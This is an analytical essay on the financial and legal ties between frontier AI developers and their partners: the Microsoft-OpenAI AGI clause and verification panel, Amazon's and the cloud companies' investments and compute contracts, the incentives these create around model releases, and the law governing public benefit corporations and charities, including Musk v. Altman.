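A harder case could arise if, in February 2028, OpenAI used its AGI to train a small, cheap model that drafts emails well and can do little else. The model would fall far short of AGI, but OpenAI would have made it after reaching AGI. "Pre-AGI" could mean less capable than AGI or earlier than AGI, and Microsoft would have a right to the email model only under the first meaning. Most of OpenAI's sales might soon come from models like this one, so the two companies would have had a strong reason to dispute the term's meaning.

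If OpenAI declared on January 1 that it had reached AGI, the only certain change that day under the October 2025 terms would favor Microsoft. The limits on computing power applied only before a declaration, so Microsoft could then use OpenAI's IP to build its own AGI at any scale. All the changes that favored OpenAI, except possibly the end of exclusivity, would have to wait until the panel verified the declaration, and the panel had no published deadline.

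If the panel verified AGI on July 1, 2028, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's research methods two and a half years early, and OpenAI would stop owing it a share of new revenue. If the panel rejected the declaration, Microsoft would keep its research rights through 2030 and its revenue share indefinitely, because the summary gave no end date for the share other than verification. The summary left open whether OpenAI could declare AGI again with the same system a month later, and whether it could recover the revenue share it had paid while the panel deliberated. Whatever the panel decided, Microsoft could use the AGI system for five years after the declaration.

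Under the April 2026 terms, none of the arrangements that either company has published would change if OpenAI declared AGI. OpenAI would continue paying Microsoft for up to three more years, and Microsoft would keep its license for five more. The only possible exception is Microsoft's access to OpenAI's methods. If the October 2025 research terms are still in force, the panel would decide whether Microsoft lost that access before the end of 2030.

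### Who gains from an early declaration

Until April 2026, OpenAI could save money and regain control of its technology by declaring AGI early, while Microsoft gained from every month of delay. Under the October 2025 terms, verification that AGI had been reached was the only published event that would end Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue, so the amount at stake grew with OpenAI's sales.

Microsoft's stake in OpenAI reduced the conflict slightly. Because Microsoft owned about 27% of the business, each dollar OpenAI paid it lowered the value of its shares by roughly 27 cents. Microsoft still gained about 73 cents, before tax, on every dollar it received because of a delay.

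These incentives would make it difficult to believe either company. Microsoft could dismiss an AGI announcement as OpenAI's attempt to stop paying, and OpenAI could object that Microsoft's engineers were paid to find that the system failed at ordinary office work. The companies therefore needed an outside panel that neither of them controlled, but they never explained how they would appoint its members. If each company had chosen half of them, for example, the result might have depended on who picked the chair.

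The panel also had no published power to act if OpenAI built AGI without declaring it. It would meet after a declaration, so it could only stop OpenAI from claiming AGI too soon. OpenAI might have had good reasons not to declare AGI. A declaration would alarm the public, attract regulators and lift the limits on Microsoft's own AGI work. It would also be an aggressive move against Microsoft, which hosted much of OpenAI's business. An undeclared AGI would remain under ordinary commercial terms, which the original exclusion of AGI was supposed to prevent. I think this would be worse for the mission than declaring AGI too soon.

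A more basic flaw of the 2023 profit test was that it measured earnings. A model that could guide an amateur through making a dangerous virus would not count as AGI under that test if hardly anyone would pay for it, so Microsoft would keep its rights to it. A shopping assistant that sold enough advertising could pass while being no more dangerous than a search engine. Profits also depend on rents, wages and competitors' prices, so a price war among AI companies could have delayed AGI, as the test defined it, by several years.

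In November 2015, while he and Musk were planning OpenAI, Altman proposed a rule based on danger. He wrote that OpenAI's bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. That threshold is no easier to measure than AGI, but disputes over it would at least have addressed the right question, which is whether a technology is dangerous.

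### What the clause was for

The evidence that OpenAI's founders meant to protect the mission is fairly good, because much of it comes from private messages they wrote before any quarrel with Microsoft. In September 2017 Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that they would not accept a structure in which he might gain absolute control of AGI. The 2018 term sheet for OpenAI's first investors put the mission ahead of profit and advised them to think of their money as a donation, since it might be "difficult to know what role money will play in a post-AGI world". In October 2022 Altman told Musk that OpenAI had needed a lot of capital while preserving a way to "give the AGI to humanity". In 2023 Musk worried that Microsoft would have "de facto control over AGI". All of these documents are trial exhibits that The Verge describes.

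In 2023, Matt Levine, a financial columnist whom Willison quotes, jokingly imagined the nonprofit's board handing the investors a check for their capped return, saying "bye", and going back to running OpenAI for the benefit of humanity. This is a fair summary of what OpenAI had told the public.

Even in Levine's version, the clause only removed the investors. It did not oblige OpenAI to do anything for humanity afterward. OpenAI could have declared AGI, ended Microsoft's rights to it and sold the same system to the same customers at a higher price. The clause protected the mission only if OpenAI's leaders intended to use their freedom well, so the protection came mainly from them.

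The other explanation is that the clause gave OpenAI bargaining power. OpenAI had little else to bargain with, since Microsoft supplied its money and computers. Microsoft could not be sure that OpenAI would never declare AGI, and OpenAI could not be sure that a declaration would survive in court, so both had reason to make a deal in which Microsoft gave OpenAI concessions in return for certainty.

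Later events fit this explanation well. In October 2025 OpenAI accepted the panel and gave Microsoft rights to models made after AGI. The same agreement gave OpenAI Microsoft's support for its corporate restructuring and permission to develop products with other companies, and it ended Microsoft's right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing contracts. GeekWire suggests that the earlier limits on joint products and computing contracts were one reason OpenAI and Amazon had not made a deal sooner, although they had signed a nondisclosure agreement in May 2023. In April 2026 OpenAI agreed that AGI would no longer end its payments to Microsoft, and it got a cap on those payments and the right to sell through any cloud.

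If OpenAI had still regarded the clause as a safeguard, it would probably have asked for another safeguard in return. In October it did get the condition about "appropriate safety guardrails" on models made after AGI, though it is unclear what that requires. The April announcement contains no safety term. I think the founders probably meant the clause sincerely in 2019, and that OpenAI's later leaders, including some of the founders, found it more useful as something to trade.

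There is also a case that OpenAI was right to give up the terms that depended on AGI. When money depends on whether a system counts as AGI, everyone who tests the system has a reason to skew the results. With fixed dates, OpenAI's researchers can report what a model can do without changing what the company owes Microsoft. This matters because governments and the public rely heavily on AI companies for information about their own models. OpenAI gave a different reason for the April terms, "greater predictability" for the two businesses.

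A fixed date removes only one reason to misstate capability. A company that is raising money or preparing to sell shares still benefits from seeming close to AGI, and one that fears regulation benefits from seeming far from it. The dates also don't depend on what the technology can do. If OpenAI builds AGI in 2028, Microsoft keeps its rights through 2032 however dangerous the system is.

Fixed dates are therefore better for honest reporting but worse for keeping control of AGI. The companies could have served both aims by setting fixed dates for the payments and separately letting OpenAI suspend the license to any model that outside testers found too dangerous. OpenAI would then save nothing on its payments by falsely claiming that a model was dangerous.

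### Amazon's conditional $35 billion

As Microsoft and OpenAI moved away from AGI-based terms, a similar condition seemed to appear in OpenAI's deal with Amazon. On February 25, 2026, The Information reported that Amazon would pay the last $35 billion of its investment only if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or pursued a stock market listing. The two companies were still negotiating, according to Reuters' *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* (2026).

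Amazon filed the final documents two days later, and they confirm half of this. Amazon's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) states that Amazon must buy the remaining shares when OpenAI lists on a US stock market or meets "specified milestones", whichever happens first. The obligation lapses if neither happens by the end of 2028.

The milestones are secret. The contract, Amazon's *Equity Commitment* (2026), has three asterisks in place of the definition of a "Mandatory Funding Event". According to a note at the top, the omitted information is confidential and "not material", although such an event could oblige Amazon to pay $35 billion for shares. OpenAI has two business days to notify Amazon of the event, and Amazon then has five business days to buy the shares.

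Asked about AGI on the day of the announcement, Altman told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." This excludes terms like Microsoft's, whose rights would have ended at AGI, but is consistent with AGI triggering a payment from Amazon. GeekWire, however, took the statement as a sign that the milestone for Amazon's payment was not AGI.

If the milestone was AGI, OpenAI had another reason to declare AGI early, since doing so would bring in money from Amazon as well as let OpenAI stop making payments. This incentive was probably weak, because OpenAI could get the same money by going public. Amazon could also buy the shares at any time, at a price fixed in February 2026 that works out to about $688 each. If OpenAI had built AGI, its shares would presumably have been worth far more, and Amazon would have hurried to buy them without being obliged to. The milestone would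 have mattered most if OpenAI met the contract's definition but investors were unimpressed.

Amazon didn't wait for either condition. It bought $13.7 billion of the shares in the second quarter of 2026 and the other $21.3 billion soon afterward, according to 钛媒体's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, a Chinese news item on Amazon's quarterly filing. OpenAI had not yet gone public or achieved what 张, in *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*, calls a major breakthrough in AI technology. That article relays reporting by the Financial Times, whose sources said Amazon agreed to pay the full amount only after OpenAI had renegotiated its contract with Microsoft in April.

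## How money moves between developers and their partners

Directions on Microsoft (2026) reported that Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI came with distribution rights for Amazon and a promise that OpenAI would buy computing on Amazon's chips. Most deals between frontier developers and cloud companies are similar. The cloud company buys shares in the developer, the developer spends much of the money renting the cloud company's computers, and the two share the income from some of the developer's sales. These payments matter for the mission because they affect how much money a developer would lose by keeping a model off the market, and which partners would lose money too.

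### The profit cap and its removal

In March 2019, OpenAI capped first-round investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and everything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit. An investor who put in $1 billion could receive at most $100 billion. If that stake would otherwise have earned $300 billion, the nonprofit would get the remaining $200 billion.

Very few investments return 100 times the money, so this cap would rarely take effect in an ordinary startup. OpenAI thought the cap might take effect in its case, because it expected success to bring "orders of magnitude more value than we'd owe" to investors and employees. It also allowed only directors without a financial stake to vote on payouts.

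OpenAI negotiated each investor's cap separately and expected to offer lower multiples in later rounds. It did not announce a multiple for Microsoft, but Microsoft's target return of $92 billion was about seven times its commitment. That target was due to grow by 20% a year. A limit growing at that rate doubles in about four years and increases tenfold in under thirteen, so the nonprofit might have waited a very long time for any returns above it.

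In October 2025 OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares. OpenAI said that Microsoft received roughly 27% of OpenAI Group PBC, worth about $135 billion, and that the Foundation held about 26%. The value of Microsoft's stake implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion. The Foundation also received a warrant for more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years.

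Whether the public purpose gained from the change depends on how much money OpenAI eventually makes. OpenAI never published the total of its caps, so the comparison in the table uses an assumed limit of $500 billion for investors and employees combined. It excludes the warrant and any new shares that OpenAI sells.

| Total that OpenAI eventually pays its owners | Nonprofit's part under the cap | Foundation's part with 26% of the shares |
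|---|---|---|
| $500 billion | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $260 billion |
| $5 trillion | $4.5 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

Under these assumptions, the Foundation does better with shares as long as the total stays below about $676 billion. It can also sell shares to fund its work now, whereas under the cap it was entitled to nothing until investors had received their full return. That is a considerable gain if OpenAI becomes a large, successful company but nothing more.

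OpenAI's founders designed the profit cap for a future in which AGI made one company extremely rich. In that future, most of the money OpenAI promised for its public purpose would no longer go to it. The Foundation's warrant would restore some of that money, but the amount depends on how many shares the warrant covers, which OpenAI left out of its announcement. The Foundation's percentage will also shrink when OpenAI sells new shares, unless the Foundation buys some of them. Microsoft's stake had already fallen to about 25% by the summer of 2026, according to Prior (2026), in *Microsoft (NASDAQ: MSFT) Books $24.1 Billion From OpenAI*.

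OpenAI had a practical reason to remove the cap on investors' returns. It wanted to raise far more money than it had sought in 2019, and investors could buy uncapped shares in its competitors. That was a good reason to offer new investors uncapped shares, but a weaker one to lift the cap for investors who had already accepted it. However, OpenAI needed Microsoft's support for the restructuring and presumably had to offer it something in return.

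### What OpenAI pays Microsoft

OpenAI pays Microsoft a share of its revenue and also buys computing from it. The share is 20%, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. It is based on sales, not profit, so OpenAI owes Microsoft $20 on a $100 sale even if it spent $90 serving the customer.

OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 whether or not OpenAI reaches AGI, up to a cap that neither company has announced. Reuters' *OpenAI, Microsoft agree to cap revenue-sharing at $38 billion, The Information reports* (2026) takes its figure from one unnamed person. If that figure is correct, OpenAI will reach the cap after $190 billion of sales, or perhaps less if earlier payments count. It will then keep all the revenue from each sale instead of 80%. Reuters noted that the cap could help OpenAI make its case to investors before a public offering.

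In October 2025 OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services from Microsoft, more than six times the reported cap on the revenue OpenAI shares with it. The companies did not say how many years the purchases would cover.

Microsoft booked $24.1 billion of revenue from OpenAI in the fiscal year that ended in June 2026, including the revenue share and the sale of services. That was about twice the $11.9 billion it had invested in OpenAI by then, out of a promised $13 billion, according to Microsoft's filing as reported in *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026).

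Microsoft must build data centers and buy chips to earn this revenue, and Prior points out that it does not disclose its profit margin on the business. Jackson Ader, an analyst at the investment bank KeyBanc, wants to know how much of the $24.1 billion is revenue share and how much is payment for services, according to 陆. The split also matters for OpenAI's independence, because the revenue share will end by 2031 at the latest, but OpenAI will need computing power for as long as it runs models.

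Microsoft has also come to depend on OpenAI. 陆 estimates that OpenAI supplied about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue in fiscal 2026. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that in the following quarter Microsoft took in $10 billion from OpenAI, about 11% of its revenue and more than it earned from Xbox. At the end of June OpenAI still owed Microsoft $6 billion, about three months of bills at the year's average rate. Cutting OpenAI off would hurt Microsoft badly, so OpenAI has more bargaining power than it had in 2019.

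### How Anthropic sells through Amazon and Google

When a business buys Claude through a cloud company's catalog, the cloud company collects the money, keeps a fee for distribution and passes the rest to Anthropic. According to 龙, in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, Reuters found in a confidential draft of Anthropic's prospectus that about $2.16 billion of sales went through Amazon and Google in 2025. That was 47% of Anthropic's revenue that year, which was $4.585 billion.

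Reuters estimated that Anthropic's partners kept about $351 million in fees. That is roughly 16% of the $2.16 billion in sales made through them, and about 8% of Anthropic's total revenue, which includes direct sales.

The share of sales made this way has risen quickly since 2023. The revenue figures below come from the prospectus, as Rijo reports them. The last column shows those figures multiplied by the cloud companies' share.

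| Period | Anthropic's revenue | Share sold through cloud companies | Sales through cloud companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $5 million |
| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |

The 2026 percentage is from EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). It covers cloud marketplaces in general, so it may include some sales through Microsoft. If the fee stayed at 16 cents, Anthropic paid its distributors about $1.25 billion in those six months. The percentage has barely changed since 2025, which suggests that Anthropic's direct sales are now growing about as fast as its sales through cloud marketplaces.

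Anthropic's 16 cents buys it access to the huge number of businesses that already have contracts with Amazon and Google. Anthropic told prospective investors that it could not easily reach so many customers by itself. But selling through the cloud companies also lets them see Anthropic's prices and commercial terms and collect payments from many of its customers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and Amazon and Google were collecting 60% of that, up from 42% a year earlier. A dispute with either company could therefore delay payment of money that Anthropic had already earned.

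The fees have also caused a dispute over how Anthropic reports its revenue. If a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon, Anthropic counts $100 as revenue and the $16 fee as a marketing expense. Counting only the remaining $84 as revenue would give the same profit. OpenAI told investors and employees that Anthropic's method inflated its revenue by billions of dollars, according to a Reuters report that 龙 describes. Anthropic replied that accounting rules call for the full amount because it sets the price and provides the service.

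Based on the fees in the draft prospectus, OpenAI's complaint looks overstated for 2025, when the other accounting method would have lowered Anthropic's revenue by only $351 million. The complaint is more plausible for 2026, because fees at the same rate would exceed $2 billion over a full year.

### Fixed bills and customers who can leave

Anthropic has to reserve computing capacity long before it knows how much it will sell. Citing Reuters, Dina (2026) reports in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that Anthropic's draft prospectus put its expected infrastructure spending with six partners at $518 billion or more over a decade. About 80% of this is spending that Anthropic either cannot cancel or must pay regardless of how much capacity it uses. If it spends less with Google than it promised, it owes Google the difference.

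By November, Anthropic's minimum spending commitment to the three big cloud companies had grown from $252.5 billion to $276.2 billion. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, breaks this down into $121.3 billion for Google, $110 billion for Amazon and $44.9 billion for Microsoft. Estimates of Anthropic's total commitment vary with how one counts chip leases and optional capacity, and Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic is on the hook for billions in compute*, puts it as high as $750 billion.

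Kahn reports that by June 2026 Anthropic's customers had committed to pay it about $10.8 billion in future revenue. Anthropic had committed about 26 times that amount to the three cloud companies alone. About 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use, and many of them can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Two customers each supplied 12% of its revenue in 2025.

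Airlines have a similar mismatch, since they lease planes for years and sell tickets a few weeks ahead. Buying ahead works very well when demand is strong. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent about twice its revenue on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2025 but only 55% of its revenue a year later, because sales grew faster than the capacity it had reserved. But the bills for reserved capacity stay the same when sales disappoint. With half the revenue in the first half of 2026, Anthropic would have spent 110% of it on compute and infrastructure.

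If Anthropic paid the fixed part of the $518 billion evenly over ten years, it would pay about $41 billion a year. Its sales in the third quarter of 2026 were running at $67 billion a year, which would cover those payments and leave $26 billion for salaries and everything else. If sales fell by half, they would no longer cover the fixed payments. The actual payments will start lower and rise, because Anthropic pays as its suppliers deliver the capacity. This gives it some time to grow, and it told investors that it must "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

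Anthropic can end its agreement with any of the three cloud companies if that company commits a serious breach and fails to fix it, and it can cancel parts of the Microsoft deal that Microsoft doesn't deliver. Its deal for up to $84.5 billion of computing from Musk's xAI is easier to leave. None of these options would help much if Anthropic decided to sell less for safety reasons, because the three big suppliers would still be meeting their obligations.

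Anthropic can also postpone some payments. The chip company Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for chip rent (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). The notes normally carry 9% interest a year, which Broadcom adds to the debt each quarter, so a $1 billion note left for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion. Postponing payment helps Anthropic through a bad year, but it has to sell even more later to cover the interest.

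OpenAI's position is probably similar, although it has published much less. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an investors' tally of signed computing contracts, puts OpenAI's total at $730.4 billion and Anthropic's at $671.5 billion, counting optional capacity in full. About $300 billion of OpenAI's total is with Oracle, a software and cloud company. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no disclosed cancellation terms, so outsiders cannot tell how much it could avoid paying by cancelling.

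### Amazon as investor, supplier, distributor and competitor

By June 2026 Amazon had invested $18 billion in Anthropic and could invest another $15 billion under a financing agreement. Anthropic had promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036. Amazon also sells Claude to its own customers and makes competing models. Google is likewise an investor, supplier, reseller and competitor, and has an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic goes public.

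To see how these interests combine, suppose a customer spends $100 on Claude through Amazon:

- **Distribution:** Amazon keeps about $16, at the 2025 rate.
- **Computing:** Anthropic's compute and infrastructure costs were 48% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If Amazon supplied all of it, that would be another $48. The real figure is lower, because Anthropic has several suppliers.
- **Ownership:** Anthropic's operating profit that quarter was about 8% of revenue. Amazon's projected stake after the public offering is 14.7%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026), so its part of the profit would be a little over $1.

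Amazon's income from distribution and computing is therefore much larger than its claim on Anthropic's current profits. But Amazon has made far more from the rising value of its Anthropic shares. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026. That is about 48 times what Amazon and Google together earned in distribution fees in all of 2025. Investors value Anthropic highly because they expect it to keep growing. Amazon gains as both an investor and a distributor when Anthropic sells more, and it would lose if Anthropic held back a model that customers wanted.

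As a competitor, Amazon has an interest in the customer switching to one of its own models, because it would then keep the whole $100, less the cost of running the model. Anthropic would still have to pay the minimum for Amazon's computers. Amazon also knows Anthropic's prices and decides which models to promote in its catalog. In the draft prospectus, Anthropic acknowledged that its dependence on a few partners might create conflicts of interest and make it harder to get computing capacity.

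Amazon also has strong reasons to treat Anthropic well. If Anthropic failed, it could not pay Amazon $110 billion, and Amazon's shares in Anthropic would lose most of their value. A modest bias by a supplier against Anthropic is a more likely danger. When chips are scarce, for example, Google has to decide whether Google DeepMind or Anthropic gets them first, and Anthropic would have trouble proving that Google had favored its own laboratory. Using several suppliers gives Anthropic some protection, though one of them, xAI, is also a direct competitor.

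The cloud companies have also invested in more than one developer. Amazon has stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest outside partner, recorded a $3.2 billion gain on its Anthropic investment in a single quarter. These overlapping investments could make it slightly easier for a developer to hold back a dangerous model. If Anthropic did so and its customers moved to OpenAI's models on Amazon's cloud, Amazon would lose little and have less reason to complain. But the decision would do little to protect the public if OpenAI's model were just as dangerous.

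Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of shares without ordinary voting rights, held mainly by strategic partners, so Amazon and Google can't simply vote for an earlier model release. Their influence comes from the conditions on their funding. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to Rijo, although Anthropic redacted the targets. If Anthropic withheld a model and missed a target as a result, it might lose funding when its sales were weakest. Of the terms Anthropic has disclosed, the revenue condition ties funding most directly to commercial performance.

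### Do fixed costs lead to earlier releases?

A developer with very high costs may be tempted to release a model before testing is finished. The usual counterargument is that high revenue lets a developer delay a release, refuse its investors' demands and fund safety research that a poorer laboratory could not afford.

Fixed computing costs make it more expensive for a developer to delay a model's release out of caution. Suppose a new model would bring in $5 billion a quarter and need $2 billion of computing to serve its customers. If the developer pays only for the computing it uses, a three-month delay costs it $3 billion. If a contract signed years earlier obliges it to pay for the computing anyway, the delay costs the full $5 billion, or somewhat less if it uses the idle chips for research or further safety tests.

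Anthropic could have afforded a $5 billion loss in June 2026. The loss would have used up less than 4% of its cash and short-term investments, so the company couldn't reasonably have blamed its computing contracts for releasing a model too soon.

But that money came mainly from investors. Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion in total, and it had an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, despite an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter. Its revenue helped indirectly by persuading investors to buy shares, so the claim that revenue makes a developer independent is only partly right. For now, Anthropic's freedom to wait depends on its investors' money, much of which it has promised to computing suppliers.

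The end of Microsoft's exclusivity is the best example of money making a developer more independent, because by 2026 OpenAI had other customers and another large investor, which strengthened its position. But OpenAI used its new freedom to sell through more cloud companies, so the episode doesn't show that a more independent developer will sell less or test its models for longer.

Anthropic's decision not to sell advertising is weaker evidence. Rijo notes that it has never sold an ad and that the prospectus contains no sign of a plan to. Its business customers bring in enough revenue that it can do without advertisers. Advertising might also put those customers off, so avoiding it may be good business and cost Anthropic nothing.

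Mowshowitz concludes from Anthropic's prospectus that the company will not slow down alone and that it plays down how much it would pay for safety. He writes that Anthropic will accept outside evaluators working inside the company but wants any further steps to apply to the whole industry. He also reads the prospectus as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in using AI to improve AI.

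This pressure comes from competitors and would exist even if Anthropic could cancel all its computing contracts. The contracts probably add to it, but neither company has published a case in which computing bills determined a release decision or strong revenue allowed it to delay a release. Even a record of falling test times would be hard to interpret, since competition and better testing tools could both shorten them.

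It would also help to know how much the developers spend on safety. Most of Anthropic's computing goes into developing new models. Serving customers cost it $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Kahn, far less than it spent on research. Some of that research makes models safer, some makes them more capable, and a single project can do both. A developer can therefore truthfully say that its customers pay for safety research even if it spends most of their money on building the next frontier model.

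Anthropic will find it harder to wait when its growth slows and its suppliers deliver more of the computing it has ordered. Its revenue grew by 144% from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, and by 45% from the second to the third. Anthropic has told investors that it expects the growth rate to keep declining.

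## What the law requires of a mission-bound company

If Anthropic's sales disappoint while it still has large computing bills to pay, its directors may have to choose between a profitable license and the company's mission. The organization's legal form determines whether anyone could sue them over that choice. A charity must use its assets for its stated purpose, and a state attorney general can sue if it does not. The directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) may balance the mission against other interests, and only certain stockholders can sue them for neglecting that balance.

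Both duties matter at OpenAI, because a charity controls the PBC that sells its models. Anthropic's founders set it up as a PBC and it has never been a charity, so its directors have only the balancing duty.

### A charity's purpose

A charity has no owners to share its profits. Its directors can pay high salaries, sign contracts and sell products, but they have to use its assets for the purpose stated in its founding documents. In 2015 OpenAI stated its purpose as funding the "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". It also said that it would try to make its technology open source and that it did not exist for anyone's private gain.

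Members of the public usually can't sue a charity for straying from its purpose, because anyone with a grievance could then burden it with lawsuits. In California, only the attorney general could sue until 1964, according to FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, a January 2026 ruling in Musk's lawsuit. That year the state's supreme court let trustees and others with a "special interest" in a charity sue as well, partly because relying on the attorney general alone was impractical. In 2005 a California appeals court applied the idea to a donor, letting a foundation sue UCLA for accepting its money for a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery and then failing to hire anyone qualified.

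The foundation had given its money for a specific purpose, which is how a donor creates a charitable trust. Such a trust needs property, a charitable purpose and some sign that the donor intended to create it. A gift to a hospital for medical research creates one, even if the hospital would do research anyway, but a gift for a charity's general purposes does not. Donors who want to be able to sue should therefore write down what their money is for.

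### What Delaware asks of a PBC's directors

A public benefit corporation (PBC) must name at least one specific public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the document that creates the company. Section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* requires directors to balance this benefit with the stockholders' financial interests and the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The section doesn't rank or weight the three interests, so a board can favor either the mission or profit in nearly every decision and still say it has balanced them.

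Under the public benefit corporation (PBC) statute, directors have no legal duty to the people who are supposed to benefit. OpenAI's Charter declared a primary fiduciary duty to humanity, but the company's PBC status doesn't allow someone to sue its directors simply as a member of humanity. People injured by a model might still sue under other laws, such as product liability law.

The directors' duties run to the company and its stockholders, and a court will treat them as having met those duties if a balancing decision passes three tests:

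- **Informed:** the directors had the relevant facts in front of them.
- **Disinterested:** they had no personal conflict. Owning the company's stock does not count as one by itself.
- **Minimally reasonable:** the decision was not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve."

Directors of ordinary companies get similar protection for business decisions, but section 365 gives a PBC's directors more. Unless they had a conflict of interest, a failure to balance the three interests does not count as bad faith or disloyalty under two other parts of Delaware law, which let companies shield directors from paying damages and cover their legal costs. A developer that wanted its directors to face more risk for neglecting the mission could give up this extra protection by adding a sentence or two to its certificate.

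Section 366 requires a PBC to report to its stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit. The report has to give the board's objectives, the standards for measuring progress, facts based on those standards and an assessment of the results. The board picks the standards, so a developer could count the safety papers its staff published and leave out the models it released before testing was complete. The developer doesn't have to publish the report or hire an outside reviewer unless its certificate or bylaws require it. It may also release several generations of models between reports.

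Under section 367, stockholders can sue over the balance only if they own at least 2% of the company's shares, alone or as a group. OpenAI was worth about $852 billion in May 2026, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026), so 2% would have cost about $17 billion. Microsoft, Amazon and the OpenAI Foundation all own that much. But Microsoft and Amazon earn money by selling OpenAI's models, and the Foundation can replace the directors without going to court.

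When a company lists its shares on a national exchange, the stake a shareholder needs in order to sue drops to $2 million of stock if that is less than 2%. For a company of OpenAI's size, that would be less than one 8,000th of the amount needed before listing, and a single well-paid engineer might hold enough stock to sue. A listing would therefore make the mission easier to enforce, although it usually also brings more pressure for profit. It would equally help investors who think the company spends too much on its mission, because they have to meet the same threshold.

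Delaware's attorney general has no independent right to sue a public benefit corporation that fails to pursue its mission. Nevada's attorney general does have that right, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI.

### A license that the safety staff oppose

Suppose a cloud company offers a developer $4 billion a year for a license to run the developer's newest model on its servers. The developer's safety team has found that the model can help people sabotage power grids, and warns the board in a memo that the cloud company monitors its customers too loosely. The directors read the memo, question both the safety team and the sales team for an afternoon, and approve the license.

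| | A charity owns the model | A Delaware PBC owns the model |
|---|---|---|
| Who could sue | The attorney general, a trustee or, in California, a donor who gave money for a specific purpose | Stockholders with 2% of the shares, or $2 million of stock if the company is listed and that is less |
| What they must prove | The license uses the charity's assets against its purpose or the donor's conditions | The directors were uninformed or had a conflict, or nobody of sound judgment would have approved |
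| What a court could order | Block the license, return assets to the charity or remove directors | Block the license; the directors are unlikely to owe damages |

Writing the memo would not give the safety staff the right to sue in either case. At the PBC, they would need to own enough stock to sue. At the charity, their best option would be to send the memo to the attorney general and hope for an investigation.

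An attorney general who sued might well lose. The charity would argue that $4 billion a year pays for a great deal of safety research, and that is hard to refute when its purpose is as broad as benefiting humanity. The attorney general's case would be stronger if the charity had promised something definite, such as publishing its models, or if most of the $4 billion went to private investors.

A stockholder suing the PBC would have an even harder time, because the directors spent an afternoon informing themselves. The safety team's memo would help show that they knew the risks when they approved the license. The outcome could change if the executives had kept the memo from the board, or if a director owned a large stake in the cloud company. Conflicts like this come up at AI companies. At trial, Musk's lawyers pointed to Altman's stakes, worth more than $1.65 billion in total, in companies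 such as Helion Energy and the chip maker Cerebras, which later signed multibillion-dollar deals with OpenAI.

If the directors turn the license down, investors who wanted the $4 billion would probably lose a lawsuit too, because they would have to show that the directors were uninformed, conflicted or wholly unreasonable. Directors of an ordinary company could also refuse, but they would be wise to give a business reason, such as the cost of a scandal. A PBC's directors can say that they gave up the money to protect the public.

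OpenAI's directors have less freedom than this. In 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured conditions that require the directors to consider only the mission when they make safety and security decisions, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had opposed OpenAI's restructuring. If granting the license counted as such a decision, the directors could not weigh the $4 billion against the danger.

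### Musk v. Altman

Musk's lawsuit was the most prominent attempt to hold an AI developer to its charitable purpose. He had given OpenAI about $38 million between 2016 and 2020, and he argued that he gave it on the condition that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. OpenAI replied that his gifts were ordinary donations without conditions.

Musk's November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but Fortune (2026) reported that only two were left when the jury trial began: breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit obtained unfairly at someone else's expense. He sought up to $134 billion for OpenAI's charitable arm, along with orders restoring OpenAI as a nonprofit and removing Altman and Brockman from their jobs.

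Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers had considered stopping OpenAI's restructuring a year earlier. If Musk's donations had created a trust, she wrote, the balance would "certainly tip toward plaintiffs", as Fortune (2025) reported. But she called the existence of a trust "a toss-up" and refused to issue an injunction, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. By the trial, OpenAI had already restructured, so Musk had to ask the court to undo the change.

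In her January 2026 ruling, which FindLaw reproduces, Gonzalez Rogers decided that Musk had enough evidence for a trial. At that stage a judge has to read the evidence in the way most favorable to the person suing, so the ruling doesn't mean she believed him. The ruling also includes several undisputed facts about OpenAI's early licensing.

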